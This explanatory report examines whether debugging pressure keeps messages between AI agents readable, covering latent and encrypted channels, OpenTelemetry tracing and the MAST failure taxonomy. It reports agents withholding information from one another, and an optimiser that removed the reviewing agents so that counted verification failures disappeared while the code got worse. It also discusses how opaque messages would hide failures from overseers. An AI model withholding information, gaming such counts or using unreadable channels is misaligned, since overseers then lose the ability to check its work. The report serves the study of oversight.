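# Debugging and tracing as a pressure to keep messages between AI agents readable

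## Why would agents' messages become unreadable, and why might debugging prevent it?

An AI agent is a large language model that receives instructions, then calls tools such as web search and reads the results in a loop until it finishes the task. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass information to one another. Companies sell these systems for long jobs such as research and programming. The agents usually communicate in ordinary written language, which leaves a record that developers can read when something goes wrong. But text is slow and expensive to generate, and it exposes material that a vendor may want to keep private, so some researchers and vendors have begun to replace it with messages that developers cannot read. It is unclear whether the need to find and fix faults will hold back this change. The question matters for AI safety because people who check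 agents for misconduct rely on the same record.

### A lead agent and two subagents

Suppose a user asks a research product why carmakers ran short of computer chips, and whether the shortage is over. A lead agent sends one subagent to research the causes of the 2021 shortage and another to research the current state of supply. Each subagent runs its own searches and sends back its findings, and the lead agent merges them into an answer. An inter-agent message is anything one agent passes to another, including corrections. This example has four, two task descriptions and two results, and the user normally sees none of them.

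The example is based on Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes how the company engineered the research feature in its Claude assistant. Anthropic at first let its lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", but the subagents misread them. One explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

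If the lead agent in the example makes this mistake, it sends both subagents the same four words. Both look into current supply, and the user gets a report that never explains why the carmakers ran short. From the report alone, a developer cannot tell whether a search failed, the lead agent dropped a finding while merging, or neither subagent looked for causes. The developer can find out in seconds by reading the two task descriptions. Anthropic addressed the problem by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. These details make the messages longer and therefore more expensive.

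### What a text message costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of words, and vendors charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices for one of the company's strongest models: $10 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $50 per million tokens it writes (output). If a subagent returns 1,000 tokens of findings, writing them costs 5 cents and the lead agent's first reading costs 1 cent. The lead agent runs in a loop, so it rereads the findings at each later step. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for text still cached from an earlier step, so each cached rereading costs a tenth of a cent.

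Text messages also take time to write and read. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The receiver then has to read the message, which is faster because a model can process a whole text in parallel. Liu (2026) explains in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text messages, that the sender converts its findings from numbers inside the network into words, and the receiver converts the words back into numbers. By Liu's rough estimate, the two conversions together take about twice as much computation as writing the message alone.

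Token use grows when many agents read the same messages. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system appends each agent's full output to a shared history that every later agent reads. If four agents in a row each write 1,000 tokens, the second reads 1,000, the third 2,000 and the fourth 3,000, so 4,000 tokens of writing lead to 6,000 tokens of reading. When *n* agents write *m* tokens each, they read *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly quadruples the reading, while the writing only doubles.

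Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentTaxo*, called this duplication a "communication tax". Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, looked for it in ChatDev, an open-source system whose agents play the staff of a software company. They ran ChatDev on 30 programming tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 and counted the tokens in every model call. On average, input made up 53.9% of the tokens, output 24.4% and the models' private reasoning 21.6%. Exchanges between the programmer and the code reviewer used 59.4% of all tokens.

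Messages don't necessarily account for half the cost, even though input makes up 53.9% of the tokens. The input also includes the program under review and each agent's standing instructions, and input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. If output costs five times as much per token and reasoning counts as output, input accounts for about 19% of the cost.

Anthropic's figure that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat should also be read with caution, because much of the increase comes from the agents' own work rather than their messages. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding tool Codex, attributes the extra tokens to the model and tool work that each subagent does for itself. In the chip-shortage example, the four messages probably account for a small share of the tokens. The incentive to shorten messages is stronger in systems like ChatDev, where agents pass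 long texts back and forth many times.

### Compressed, latent and encrypted messages

The mildest departure from plain text is to send less of it. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol, PACT, that cuts each message to three fields: the action the sender took or the receiver should take next, the evidence behind it, and the result. A subagent's two pages on the 2021 shortage might shrink to a line on what it searched, a line listing the sources it used, and the finding that carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic. This compressed text is meant to save tokens, and the developer and any other model can still read it.

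How much a developer loses depends on what the sender leaves out. Huang and colleagues compared five ways of passing on an agent's output, from all of it to only the conclusion, and found that a message's shortness alone was a poor guide to how well it worked. Sending only the conclusion worked fairly well in a fixed sequence of agents, but badly when two agents each held half the evidence, because each needed the other's evidence too. This is mildly good news for debugging, since a developer tracing a wrong answer also wants to know what the sender did and why. A developer can also log the full output before the system cuts it down.

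In a latent message, the sender passes on some of the numbers its network has computed instead of words. These might be its KV cache (the key and value vectors a model stores for text it has already processed), and the receiver continues from there. Developers again want efficiency, and they also hope to convey more than words do. *Interlat*, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), is based on the view that natural language limits what agents can convey. Liu puts the limit at 15 to 17 bits per token, compared with a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits for one of the model's internal vectors. Raw capacity overstates the benefit, though, and Liu acknowledges that a richer message does not always hold more useful information.

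A model can use a latent message only if it is a copy of the sender or if engineers have built a translation between the two models' internal numbers. A developer who opens the log finds arrays of numbers. *HyLaT* (2026), which proposes sending a short text alongside the vectors, describes purely latent communication as opaque to users. Most of these methods also need access to the inner workings of both models, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot build such a channel. The vendor can, and so can anyone who runs models with downloadable weights.

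At least one vendor may already be using vectors for reasoning within a model, though this is not evidence that agents send them to each other. *What is neuralese?*, an essay from September 2026, relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra does part of its own reasoning in vectors but still needs written reasoning to work well.

Encrypted messages are a different case, because the text still exists. In OpenAI's multi-agent service for developers, the developer can see which agent sent a message and which one received it, but sees the message itself only as ciphertext. The receiving model gets ordinary text, so OpenAI's systems must decrypt the message along the way, and the company can presumably read it.

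Encrypting messages between agents saves no computation, because the sender still writes every token, the receiver still reads every token, and encrypting and decrypting add more work. OpenAI must therefore have had another reason to encrypt Codex's messages, but it had not stated one when The Decoder published *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The article names privacy and protection against rivals who might train on the messages as plausible reasons.

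Developers can't read either latent or encrypted messages. A vendor could make encrypted messages readable just by changing a policy, but a latent message has no text to release, so somebody would first have to work out what its numbers mean.

### The argument that debugging keeps messages readable

These motives compete with a commercial one, the need to repair a faulty product. Anthropic found that agents make different decisions from run to run even when their prompts are identical. A developer therefore often cannot reproduce a fault by running the system again, and the record of the failed run may be the only evidence. Faults also pass from one agent to another. In the example, the lead agent wrote a bad instruction, two subagents followed it competently, and the damage appeared only in the final report. To fix the fault, the developer has to know which instruction to rewrite.

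If a team can read the messages, it finds that instruction, changes it and tries again. Otherwise it has to guess, and each wrong guess means another round of changes and test runs. Over some months, the readable system should become the more reliable one. Customers care a good deal about reliability, and few will notice a saving of several cents on a report. Developers will favour platforms that let them see what went wrong, so vendors that hide messages will lose business to those that show them.

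If this is right, keeping messages readable does not depend on regulation or concern for safety. Oversight could make the system perform better, because people can improve a system they can read, though they usually expect oversight to make it slower or weaker. Liu, who is otherwise sympathetic to latent channels, calls the text record an audit log and a debugging surface, and lists both debugging and safety review as reasons to keep natural language.

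Habit would strengthen the effect, because people build their tools, training and technical standards around text while they still do much of the debugging. Even if AI systems later repair each other without human help, text may already be the default, and no vendor may have a strong enough reason to abandon it.

Liu's conditions for preferring latent messages include closely coupled agents, compatible models, a pressing need for speed, and messages that the user does not need to see. The four messages in the chip-shortage example meet the last condition. Since developers need to read these messages but the user does not, the pressure to keep them readable has to come from developers.

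The argument rests on two premises. One is that the text of the messages contains the cause of failures. That is true in the example, where the fault is in a task description, but Anthropic's experience is less clear. When users complained that its agents were "not finding obvious information", the team suspected bad search queries, poor choices of source or failing tools. It could diagnose the failures only after it had added full tracing, a linked record of the steps in each run. But all three suspected causes involve how a subagent uses its tools, and a developer may be able to see that even when the messages between agents are unreadable. In OpenAI's service, the developer's own application executes calls to the tools the developer has defined, so those calls must be readable. Anthropic also reports finding root causes by monitoring how agents make decisions and interact, without monitoring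 the contents of individual conversations. If most faults are of this sort, unreadable messages would make debugging only a little harder.

The argument also depends on the people who choose the message format being the ones who have to debug the system. This is true of a team that runs its own models and designs its own messages, because its own engineers lose the evidence if it switches to vectors. It is less true of a hosted service, where the vendor chooses the format but the customer has to explain a bad report. The customer's trouble then affects the vendor only through complaints and lost sales, and only if the customer can go elsewhere. Encryption widens this gap, since a vendor that holds the keys can still debug its own products while its customers cannot debug theirs. With vectors, however, the vendor's engineers would see the same arrays of numbers as everyone else, so the vendor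 has its own reason to hesitate before switching to them.

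## What do tracing tools record, and what does recording cost?

Anthropic could diagnose its research agents' failures only after it added full tracing. The method comes from ordinary software. When a customer presses "buy" on a shopping site, the request may pass through separate programs for the basket, the payment and the stock, often on different machines. Each program keeps its own log, and a reader can't easily tell which lines belong to which purchase. Distributed tracing fixes this by giving each request an identifier, which every program passes on when it calls the next one.

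### How a trace is made

Tracing a multi-agent system works in much the same way. In the chip-shortage example, the tracing software creates a trace identifier when the user's question reaches the lead agent. For each model call or tool call, the software opens a span, a timed record that contains the trace identifier, its own identifier, and that of its parent (the span that started it). When the call ends, the software adds details such as the number of tokens or an error code and closes the span. A viewing program can use the parent identifiers to draw the run as a tree, with the lead agent at the top and each subagent's searches further down.

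If two agents run in the same program, the tracing library usually records the open span as the parent of the next one. If a subagent runs on another machine, the lead agent's side has to attach the trace identifier and its current span's identifier to the message, and the subagent's side has to read them before it opens a span. Engineers call this context propagation. If either side skips it, the subagent's work appears as a separate trace with no visible connection to the lead agent. The identifiers travel alongside the text, so they would still link the spans if a vendor encrypted the text or replaced it with vectors.

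*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that gives each message between agents two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. The spans hold the sender, the receiver, the channel, a message identifier, a short preview of the text, and a hash computed from the text. Identical texts have identical hashes. In the example, the lead agent sent both subagents the same four words, so a developer could see from the matching hashes that the lead agent had failed to divide the task, without reading either message. If the messages were encrypted, the hashes would normally differ, because most modern encryption schemes add fresh randomness and turn the same text into different ciphertext each time.

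### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Many tracing tools follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records that software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names, so one company's viewer can read traces from another company's agents. Ordinary tracing already had spans for web requests and database queries but, as the database company Greptime (2026) points out, none for invoking an agent.

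The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). On 4 December, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) still listed the whole repository's status as "Development", so the field names can still change. The table gives the main fields as of April 2026, from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion page, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

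| Span | Fields available by default | Fields the developer has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, model, token counts, reason the model stopped, error type | Standing instructions, messages the model read, messages it wrote, tool definitions |
| Agent call | The same, plus the agent's name, identifier, version and description | As for a model call |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description, call identifier, error type | Arguments, result |

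By default, a trace leaves out the text agents write to each other. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that text can be expensive to store, that regulations may restrict it, and that the people who run a system should not necessarily see its users' data. Developers who want the text can record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry suggests for settings such as testing before release. For live products with a lot of data or sensitive content, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference on the span.

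No standard operation covers sending a message from one agent to another, so the text ends up in other fields. In a worked example from Sentry's *AI Agent Observability*, a research agent hands over to a writing agent by calling a tool named "transfer_to_writer", and the writing agent's span is nested under that tool call. The message between them would appear in the tool's arguments and perhaps again in the writing agent's recorded input. Both fields are off unless the developer turns them on.

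OpenTelemetry's defaults weaken the argument that debugging keeps messages readable. They leave message text out of traces, so a team that accepts them would lose nothing from its traces if a vendor started encrypting messages. The team would lose the option of turning on text recording after a fault appears, but that option only helps with later runs, and the fault may not recur for some time.

### Langfuse, Honeycomb and Datadog

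Langfuse's open-source tracing software nests each subagent's work under the agent that called it and joins spans from separate services into one trace (Langfuse, 2024). Langfuse also notes that two runs can start from the same question and diverge only because the agents had different context, such as instructions, retrieved documents or memory. A message from another agent becomes part of that context, so a developer comparing a good run with a bad one would want to read it.

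A developer could use many features of tracing tools without being able to read the agents' messages. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation type. It advises developers to give every agent a unique name and to pass a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span, so that the failure is visible at the agent that made the call. Honeycomb's Agent Timeline shows model calls, tool calls and handoffs from several traces in a single view, according to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*. Datadog converts the OpenTelemetry fields into its own displays of latency, token use, cost, model and the reason a model stopped.

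Coding assistants emit similar records. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* listed full traces for Copilot in the VS Code editor, beta tracing for Claude Code, and log events and metrics for Codex.

### The chip-shortage run as a trace

Suppose the developer of the research product has switched on text capture. The table shows a simplified trace of the run in which the lead agent gives both subagents the same short instruction. The numbers are illustrative.

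| Span | Parent | Seconds | Tokens in / out | Text on the span | If messages are opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead agent runs | none | 0–77 | – | – | – |
| 2. Model call: divide the task | 1 | 0–5 | 1,500 / 80 | "Research the semiconductor shortage", sent twice | Blank |
| 3. Subagent A runs | 1 | 5–45 | – | – | – |
| 4. Model call: plan a search | 3 | 5–8 | 1,206 / 30 | The task description, as received | Blank |
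| 5. Tool call: web search | 3 | 8–10 | – | Query: "semiconductor shortage 2026" | Readable |
| 6. Model call: write findings | 3 | 10–45 | 9,236 / 1,000 | Findings on current supply | Blank |
| 7. Subagent B runs | 1 | 5–47 | – | – | – |
| 8. Model call: plan a search | 7 | 5–8 | 1,206 / 30 | The task description, as received | Blank |
| 9. Tool call: web search | 7 | 8–11 | – | Query: "chip supply outlook 2026" | Readable |
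| 10. Model call: write findings | 7 | 11–47 | 9,410 / 980 | Findings on current supply | Blank |
| 11. Model call: write the report | 1 | 47–77 | 3,560 / 900 | Final report | Readable |

A trace of encrypted messages still shows the timing, parent links, token counts, tool names and error codes, as long as the vendor keeps reporting them, but not the task descriptions or findings. Latent messages also make the token counts less informative, because vectors are not tokens. If the subagents sent their findings as vectors, spans 6 and 10 might show almost no output, and the input count on span 11 would no longer reflect how much the lead agent had received.

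The developer could still infer a lot. Both search queries are about 2026, so neither subagent looked for the causes of the 2021 shortage. Both subagents also started from exactly 1,206 tokens, and if their standing instructions take up about 1,200 of those, the task descriptions must have been very short. A bad instruction seems the most likely cause, but the developer can't confirm it, because both subagents could have ignored a short, clear instruction. The developer also has no wording to correct. Even this partial diagnosis depends on seeing the search queries, which aren't recorded by default and might be unavailable if the search ran on a vendor's servers.

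Every call in this trace succeeded, so an alarm triggered by error codes would not go off, whether or not the messages were readable. Someone would have to notice that the report was poor.

Delays are easier than other problems to find without the text of messages. To see how delays spread, Seyedghorban and colleagues used llmmas-otel to insert a one-second pause into a two-agent demo and into ChatDev, the simulated software company. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each per condition. In the demo, pausing the message from the planning agent to the coding agent lengthened the run by 1.3 seconds on average, and pausing a model call lengthened it by 1.05 seconds. In ChatDev, the average increases were 59 and 48 seconds. They think the delay cascades through later steps, but the median increases in ChatDev were only 6.6 and 13.9 seconds. A pause doesn't change what a message says, and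 run times vary anyway, so a few long runs that had little to do with the pause may account for much of the average.

### What researchers' logging tools capture

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares 16 approaches to logging in detail. The approaches collect records over a whole run, at individual model and tool calls, or at the points where agents communicate. They commonly record inputs, results, timing and some account of which agent was doing what. Fewer record the agents' stated reasoning or the permissions under which they acted.

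The approaches also capture interactions between agents less consistently than each agent's own actions. A system may log every step of the lead agent and both subagents without logging which instruction led to which search. Detailed logs are therefore not necessarily sufficient evidence, as Wang and colleagues put it. A tool can also log an agent's reasoning only if the agent writes it out, and later analysis can at best infer what is missing. Readable messages would supply a link between agents' actions that logs often lack, but a developer who has every message may still not know why the lead agent wrote a bad one.

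Most of the approaches collect records through code inside the agent's framework, but some intercept traffic from outside. AgentSight, for example, observes model calls by placing probes where a program passes data to its network-encryption library and to the operating system. Outside observation usually gives less context about which agent was acting. It also wouldn't reveal the contents of OpenAI's encrypted messages, since the developer's program receives only the ciphertext.

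### Storage, sampling and privacy

A trace stores the same text many times, because each model call records the whole chat history in the field for messages the model has read. If an agent makes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to its history, the spans hold 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, although only 20,000 of them are new. At roughly four bytes per token of English, that is 840 kilobytes per run instead of 80. A product with a million such runs a month would store 840 gigabytes.

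The histories are also getting longer. Datadog's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* (2026), which draws on usage data from thousands of customers, reports that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled for teams with median use and quadrupled for heavy users.

Still, storage costs little compared with the model calls. At the GPT-6 Astra prices, input alone for the 20 calls costs about 39 cents, assuming every reread token comes from the cache. Storing the text of that run costs less than a tenth of a cent, even at a dollar per gigabyte. Logging latent messages would take far more space. By Liu's figure of over 40,000 bits per internal vector, a message of 1,000 vectors takes up at least 5 megabytes, while 1,000 tokens of text take up about 4 kilobytes. The developer also can't read the logged vectors.

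Splunk, a monitoring company that Cisco owns, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that monitoring cost more than the infrastructure being monitored in 57% of their organisations, and that half had received a surprise monitoring bill that year. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) adds that 60% found unexpected spikes more of a strain than high but steady costs. These figures cover all kinds of monitoring, so they don't give the cost of storing agents' messages, but they suggest why a team might leave text capture off.

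Teams can cut the volume by sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. This is risky for agents, because a developer often can't reproduce a failed run. If one run in 1,000 fails and the team keeps one trace in ten, it will have a trace of only one failure per 10,000 runs on average. A sampler can wait until a run ends and keep the trace if it contains errors, but it would drop a run like the one in the table, whose trace contains no errors. OpenTelemetry's design partly solves this problem, because a team can send the text to separate storage even for runs whose traces the sampler drops.

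Privacy is probably the stronger reason to leave text out of a trace. Agents' messages can repeat whatever the user typed, and the arguments of a tool call may include a password or an access key. Once the text is in a trace, anyone who can open the monitoring dashboard can read it. Holloran warns that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than a team's own database. Some products restrict who can see the text. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a service that logs every model and tool call passing through it, but shows the full prompts and responses only to people in approved roles. Restricting access this way protects users and still lets a team debug from the text, so privacy is a weak reason to stop developers from reading messages at all.

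### How many teams trace their agents

Tracing is already common. LangChain, which sells a tracing product, found in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents, and that 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls.

Another vendor, Dynatrace, had the research firm Qualtrics survey 919 leaders responsible for AI at companies with revenue above $100 million. LeMagIT's *IA agentique* reports that the survey covered 15 countries in November and December 2025. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports that nearly 70% used observability tools while introducing agents, and about half monitored them with logs, metrics and traces. Dynatrace also found that 44% manually review the communication flows between agents. This is fairly direct evidence that people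 look at how agents communicate, though some respondents may only check which agent called which. Dynatrace thinks this manual work limits how far companies can scale up their agents.

Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 165 of whom build agents. Only 47% of the builders said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. Agent behaviour, which includes tool use and interactions between agents, was named as a blind spot by 62%, and 52% said they learn of problems through customer complaints. Monte Carlo sells observability software and benefits from reporting such gaps, but its figures are compatible with LangChain's, because a team can have detailed traces and still struggle to find a fault in them. Some of the teams in LangChain's 62% will also have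 left text capture off, and their current traces would lose little if messages became unreadable.

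## How do multi-agent systems fail, and which failures show only in the messages?

Debugging can keep messages readable only if developers find things in them that the rest of a trace doesn't contain. How often that happens depends on how multi-agent systems fail. Much of the public evidence comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open-source systems and found failure rates from 41% to 86.7%. Each system had its own tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The researchers used the traces to classify the ways the systems failed, and called the result MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

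### How the Berkeley researchers built MAST

Six experts began by reading about 150 traces from five of the systems. They used grounded theory, which meant starting without a list of categories, labeling whatever they saw going wrong, and revising the labels until further reading turned up nothing new. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. If the six divided the traces evenly, they spent an average of at least 48 minutes per trace, even with the full text available.

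To check that different people would apply the labels in the same way, three experts separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The final rounds averaged 0.88, which is high, but the annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their differences. On two systems that weren't used to build the taxonomy, the score was 0.79.

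The team then had OpenAI's o1 model label traces, using the definitions and some examples from the experts. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of labels. Most failures are absent from most traces, though, so two annotators will often agree by chance. The model's kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had not marked 17% of the failures it reported. The team used the model to extend the dataset to 1,642 traces from all seven systems, at an average cost of $1.80 per trace.

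### The 14 failure modes

The table uses the percentages in the latest version of the paper, from October 2025. They add up to 100%, so they are shares of all failures in the dataset, not of runs. One run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks the task's requirements or limits | 11.8% |
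| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent carries on as if recent exchanges had not happened | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
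| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when its information is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift to a different problem | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% |
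| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result, but badly | 9.1% |

Earlier versions of the paper have different numbers. In one, system design accounts for 37.2% of failures, each of the other two categories for 31.4%, and information withholding for 6.0% instead of 0.8%. The dataset changed between versions, so the drop doesn't mean that agents got better at sharing information.

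A run from AG2, a framework for building agents, illustrates the system design category. The problem was about ribbon for gift bows but left out the ribbon's length and the size of a bow. One agent correctly replied that it was unsolvable. The other answered with a stock instruction to continue, the first said again that it needed more information, and the exchange repeated. Neither agent had a rule for stopping when a problem has no answer.

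The example of inter-agent misalignment comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent had read documentation saying the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong, without mentioning that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

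In one task verification failure, AG2 agents had to find a forgotten quiz score from eight known scores and an average of 70 across all nine quizzes. They counted ten quizzes and answered 130, although no other score was above 100. The right answer was 60. Anyone who added up the scores again would have caught the mistake.

### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues used their findings to repair two systems. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, they had seen the chief product officer end discussions before the chief executive agreed. They rewrote the agents' instructions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and told the testing agent to look for unusual cases. Success on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%. A second repair made the work loop back until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program had passed all its reviews, and success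 reached 40.6%. The two repairs produced three and five more working programs than the original system. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, they added 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points.

The AG2 results were mixed too. On 200 school-maths problems, a clearer prompt with a verification step raised accuracy with GPT-4 from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it only to 85.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. With GPT-4o, each change added between four and five percentage points.

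The first ChatDev repair suggests that reading messages can be valuable even when the failure it reveals is rare. Agents acting outside their roles make up only 1.5% of failures, but part of the repair, which added nine points overall, came from noticing one agent overrule another.

Later work produced larger gains. In a November 2025 blog post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues reported that they had used MAST labels to replace a redundant agent and give the others memory, which improved one system's performance by 53% with the same underlying model. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery* (December 2025), they let a program called OpenEvolve edit a system's code and keep the edits that reduced labelled failures. The original system had 38 failures across six tasks, and the best version had about one per task. The best version had narrower instructions, an extra agent for checking, and explicit rules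 about which agent received each message.

When the researchers also let OpenEvolve choose the agents, it replaced the tester and the reviewer with a second programmer. The verification failures disappeared from the count, but the code got worse. Hiding messages could likewise make a system look better than it is, because an annotator can't label failures in messages it can't read.

### IT-operations agents

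Most of these systems were research projects, but the Berkeley team and IBM Research have also applied MAST to work that companies pay people to do. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the first results in December, and *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in February. The tasks came from *ITBench*, a benchmark whose initial 102 scenarios were based on real IT work. In this study, the agent had to diagnose faults in running computer systems by querying logs and measurements.

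The researchers labelled 310 traces from three models. Recall here is roughly the share of correct findings that the agent included in its short list of answers.

| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, also had the simplest failures. It typically found the right signals and then declared success without checking them, and incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B's small early mistakes tended to lead to others. It lost track of its history in 24% of traces, compared with 7% for Kimi-K2 and none for Gemini-3-Flash. Reasoning-action mismatch appeared in 94% of its traces and 31% of Gemini-3-Flash's. Kimi-K2 often stopped too early or failed to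 stop at all.

Sebin and colleagues also separated fatal failures from harmless ones. Step repetition, for example, appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, because someone diagnosing an outage has good reason to check the same measurement repeatedly. But they list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

The study recommends that the system require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it marks a fault as fixed, and that developers put the stopping rules in ordinary code. A developer could identify both repairs from tool records and step counts, without reading messages between agents. But the traces record an agent working with its tools, so they may contain few or no such messages. The study is therefore better evidence that many MAST failures also affect single agents than that messages between agents are unimportant.

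### Which evidence reveals each failure

Cemri and colleagues sort failures by what goes wrong. When messages are opaque, what a developer has to read to notice each failure matters more, so the table sorts the modes by the least evidence that would usually be enough. This sorting is this report's own, based on the MAST definitions and trace excerpts, and some placements are debatable. "Timing and counts" means what a trace still shows without any text, such as the order of steps and the number of tokens. "Tool records" includes the final output, which the developer can always read.

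| Evidence needed | Failure mode | What a developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and counts (30.3%) | Step repetition | The same calls recur with similar token counts |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The run goes on and on, perhaps until it hits a limit |
| | Conversation reset | An agent's input shrinks back to its starting size |
| Tool records (45.5%) | Disobey task specification | The product lacks something the user asked for |
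| | Loss of conversation history | An agent returns to an approach it had already abandoned |
| | Task derailment | The commands or the final answer concern another problem |
| | Premature termination | The run ends with a required action missing |
| | No or incomplete verification | The records contain no adequate test |
| | Incorrect verification | A test ran, but it tested the wrong thing |
| Message text (24.2%) | Disobey role specification | An agent takes a decision that belongs to another |
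| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent receives an ambiguous instruction and guesses |
| | Information withholding | A message omits something the sender knew |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives good advice and doesn't use it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's stated plan differs from what it does |

On this sorting, a developer could notice about three-quarters of the failures without reading any messages between agents. Reasoning-action mismatch makes up more than half of the message-text group, but its placement there is the most doubtful because the evidence for it is often an agent's own written reasoning rather than a message it sent. If that reasoning stays readable while messages become opaque, only 11% of failures strictly need message text.

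Sometimes an agent's message doesn't match its reasoning. In one run of HyperAgent, a system for fixing software bugs, an agent called the Navigator worked out a complete fix. It then told the Planner only where the relevant code was, and the Planner started looking for a fix. A developer who could read the Navigator's reasoning but not its message would probably assume it had passed the fix on.

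Incorrect verification could be grouped with the failures that show in tool records or with those that show only in message text. When a testing agent runs a program, the tool records show what it tested, but when a reviewing agent reads the code and approves it, the approval and the reasons for it are in a message. Counting the whole mode as message text would raise that group's share to about a third.

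Loss of conversation history is hard to classify because the software may cut off part of an agent's history, which lowers the input token count, or the agent may fail to use history it still has. In another HyperAgent run, an agent found that a software library was missing and switched to a different one, then later went back to the missing library as if it had never switched. Its history may have been intact, in which case the token counts would look normal, but the mistake is visible in its commands.

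Counts can also mislead. A conversation may restart because the system shortened its history on purpose, and a run may be long just because the task is hard. In the ribbon example, the step count would show that something was repeating, but the developer would have to read the exchange to learn that the problem had no answer.

The tool-records group also poses a practical difficulty. In the AG2 maths system, one agent sends code to another as a message, and the second agent runs it. If the messages were opaque and the system kept no separate record of the code, the developer could read neither the message nor the code. The 45.5% therefore holds only for systems that log tool use separately, and AG2 supplied 597 of the 1,642 traces.

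The percentages also don't reflect how harmful each failure is. When Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company, they found information withholding only in the failed runs. This would make it more important than its 0.8% share suggests. But their percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per system, and if that was the sample size, the finding rests on one run from each.

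### Agents that work for different people

Message text probably matters more when the agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent acted for a separate person or organisation and held private documents and instructions. The study used newer models than MAST did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in working products such as Claude Code and Codex, and its taxonomy has 20 failure modes.
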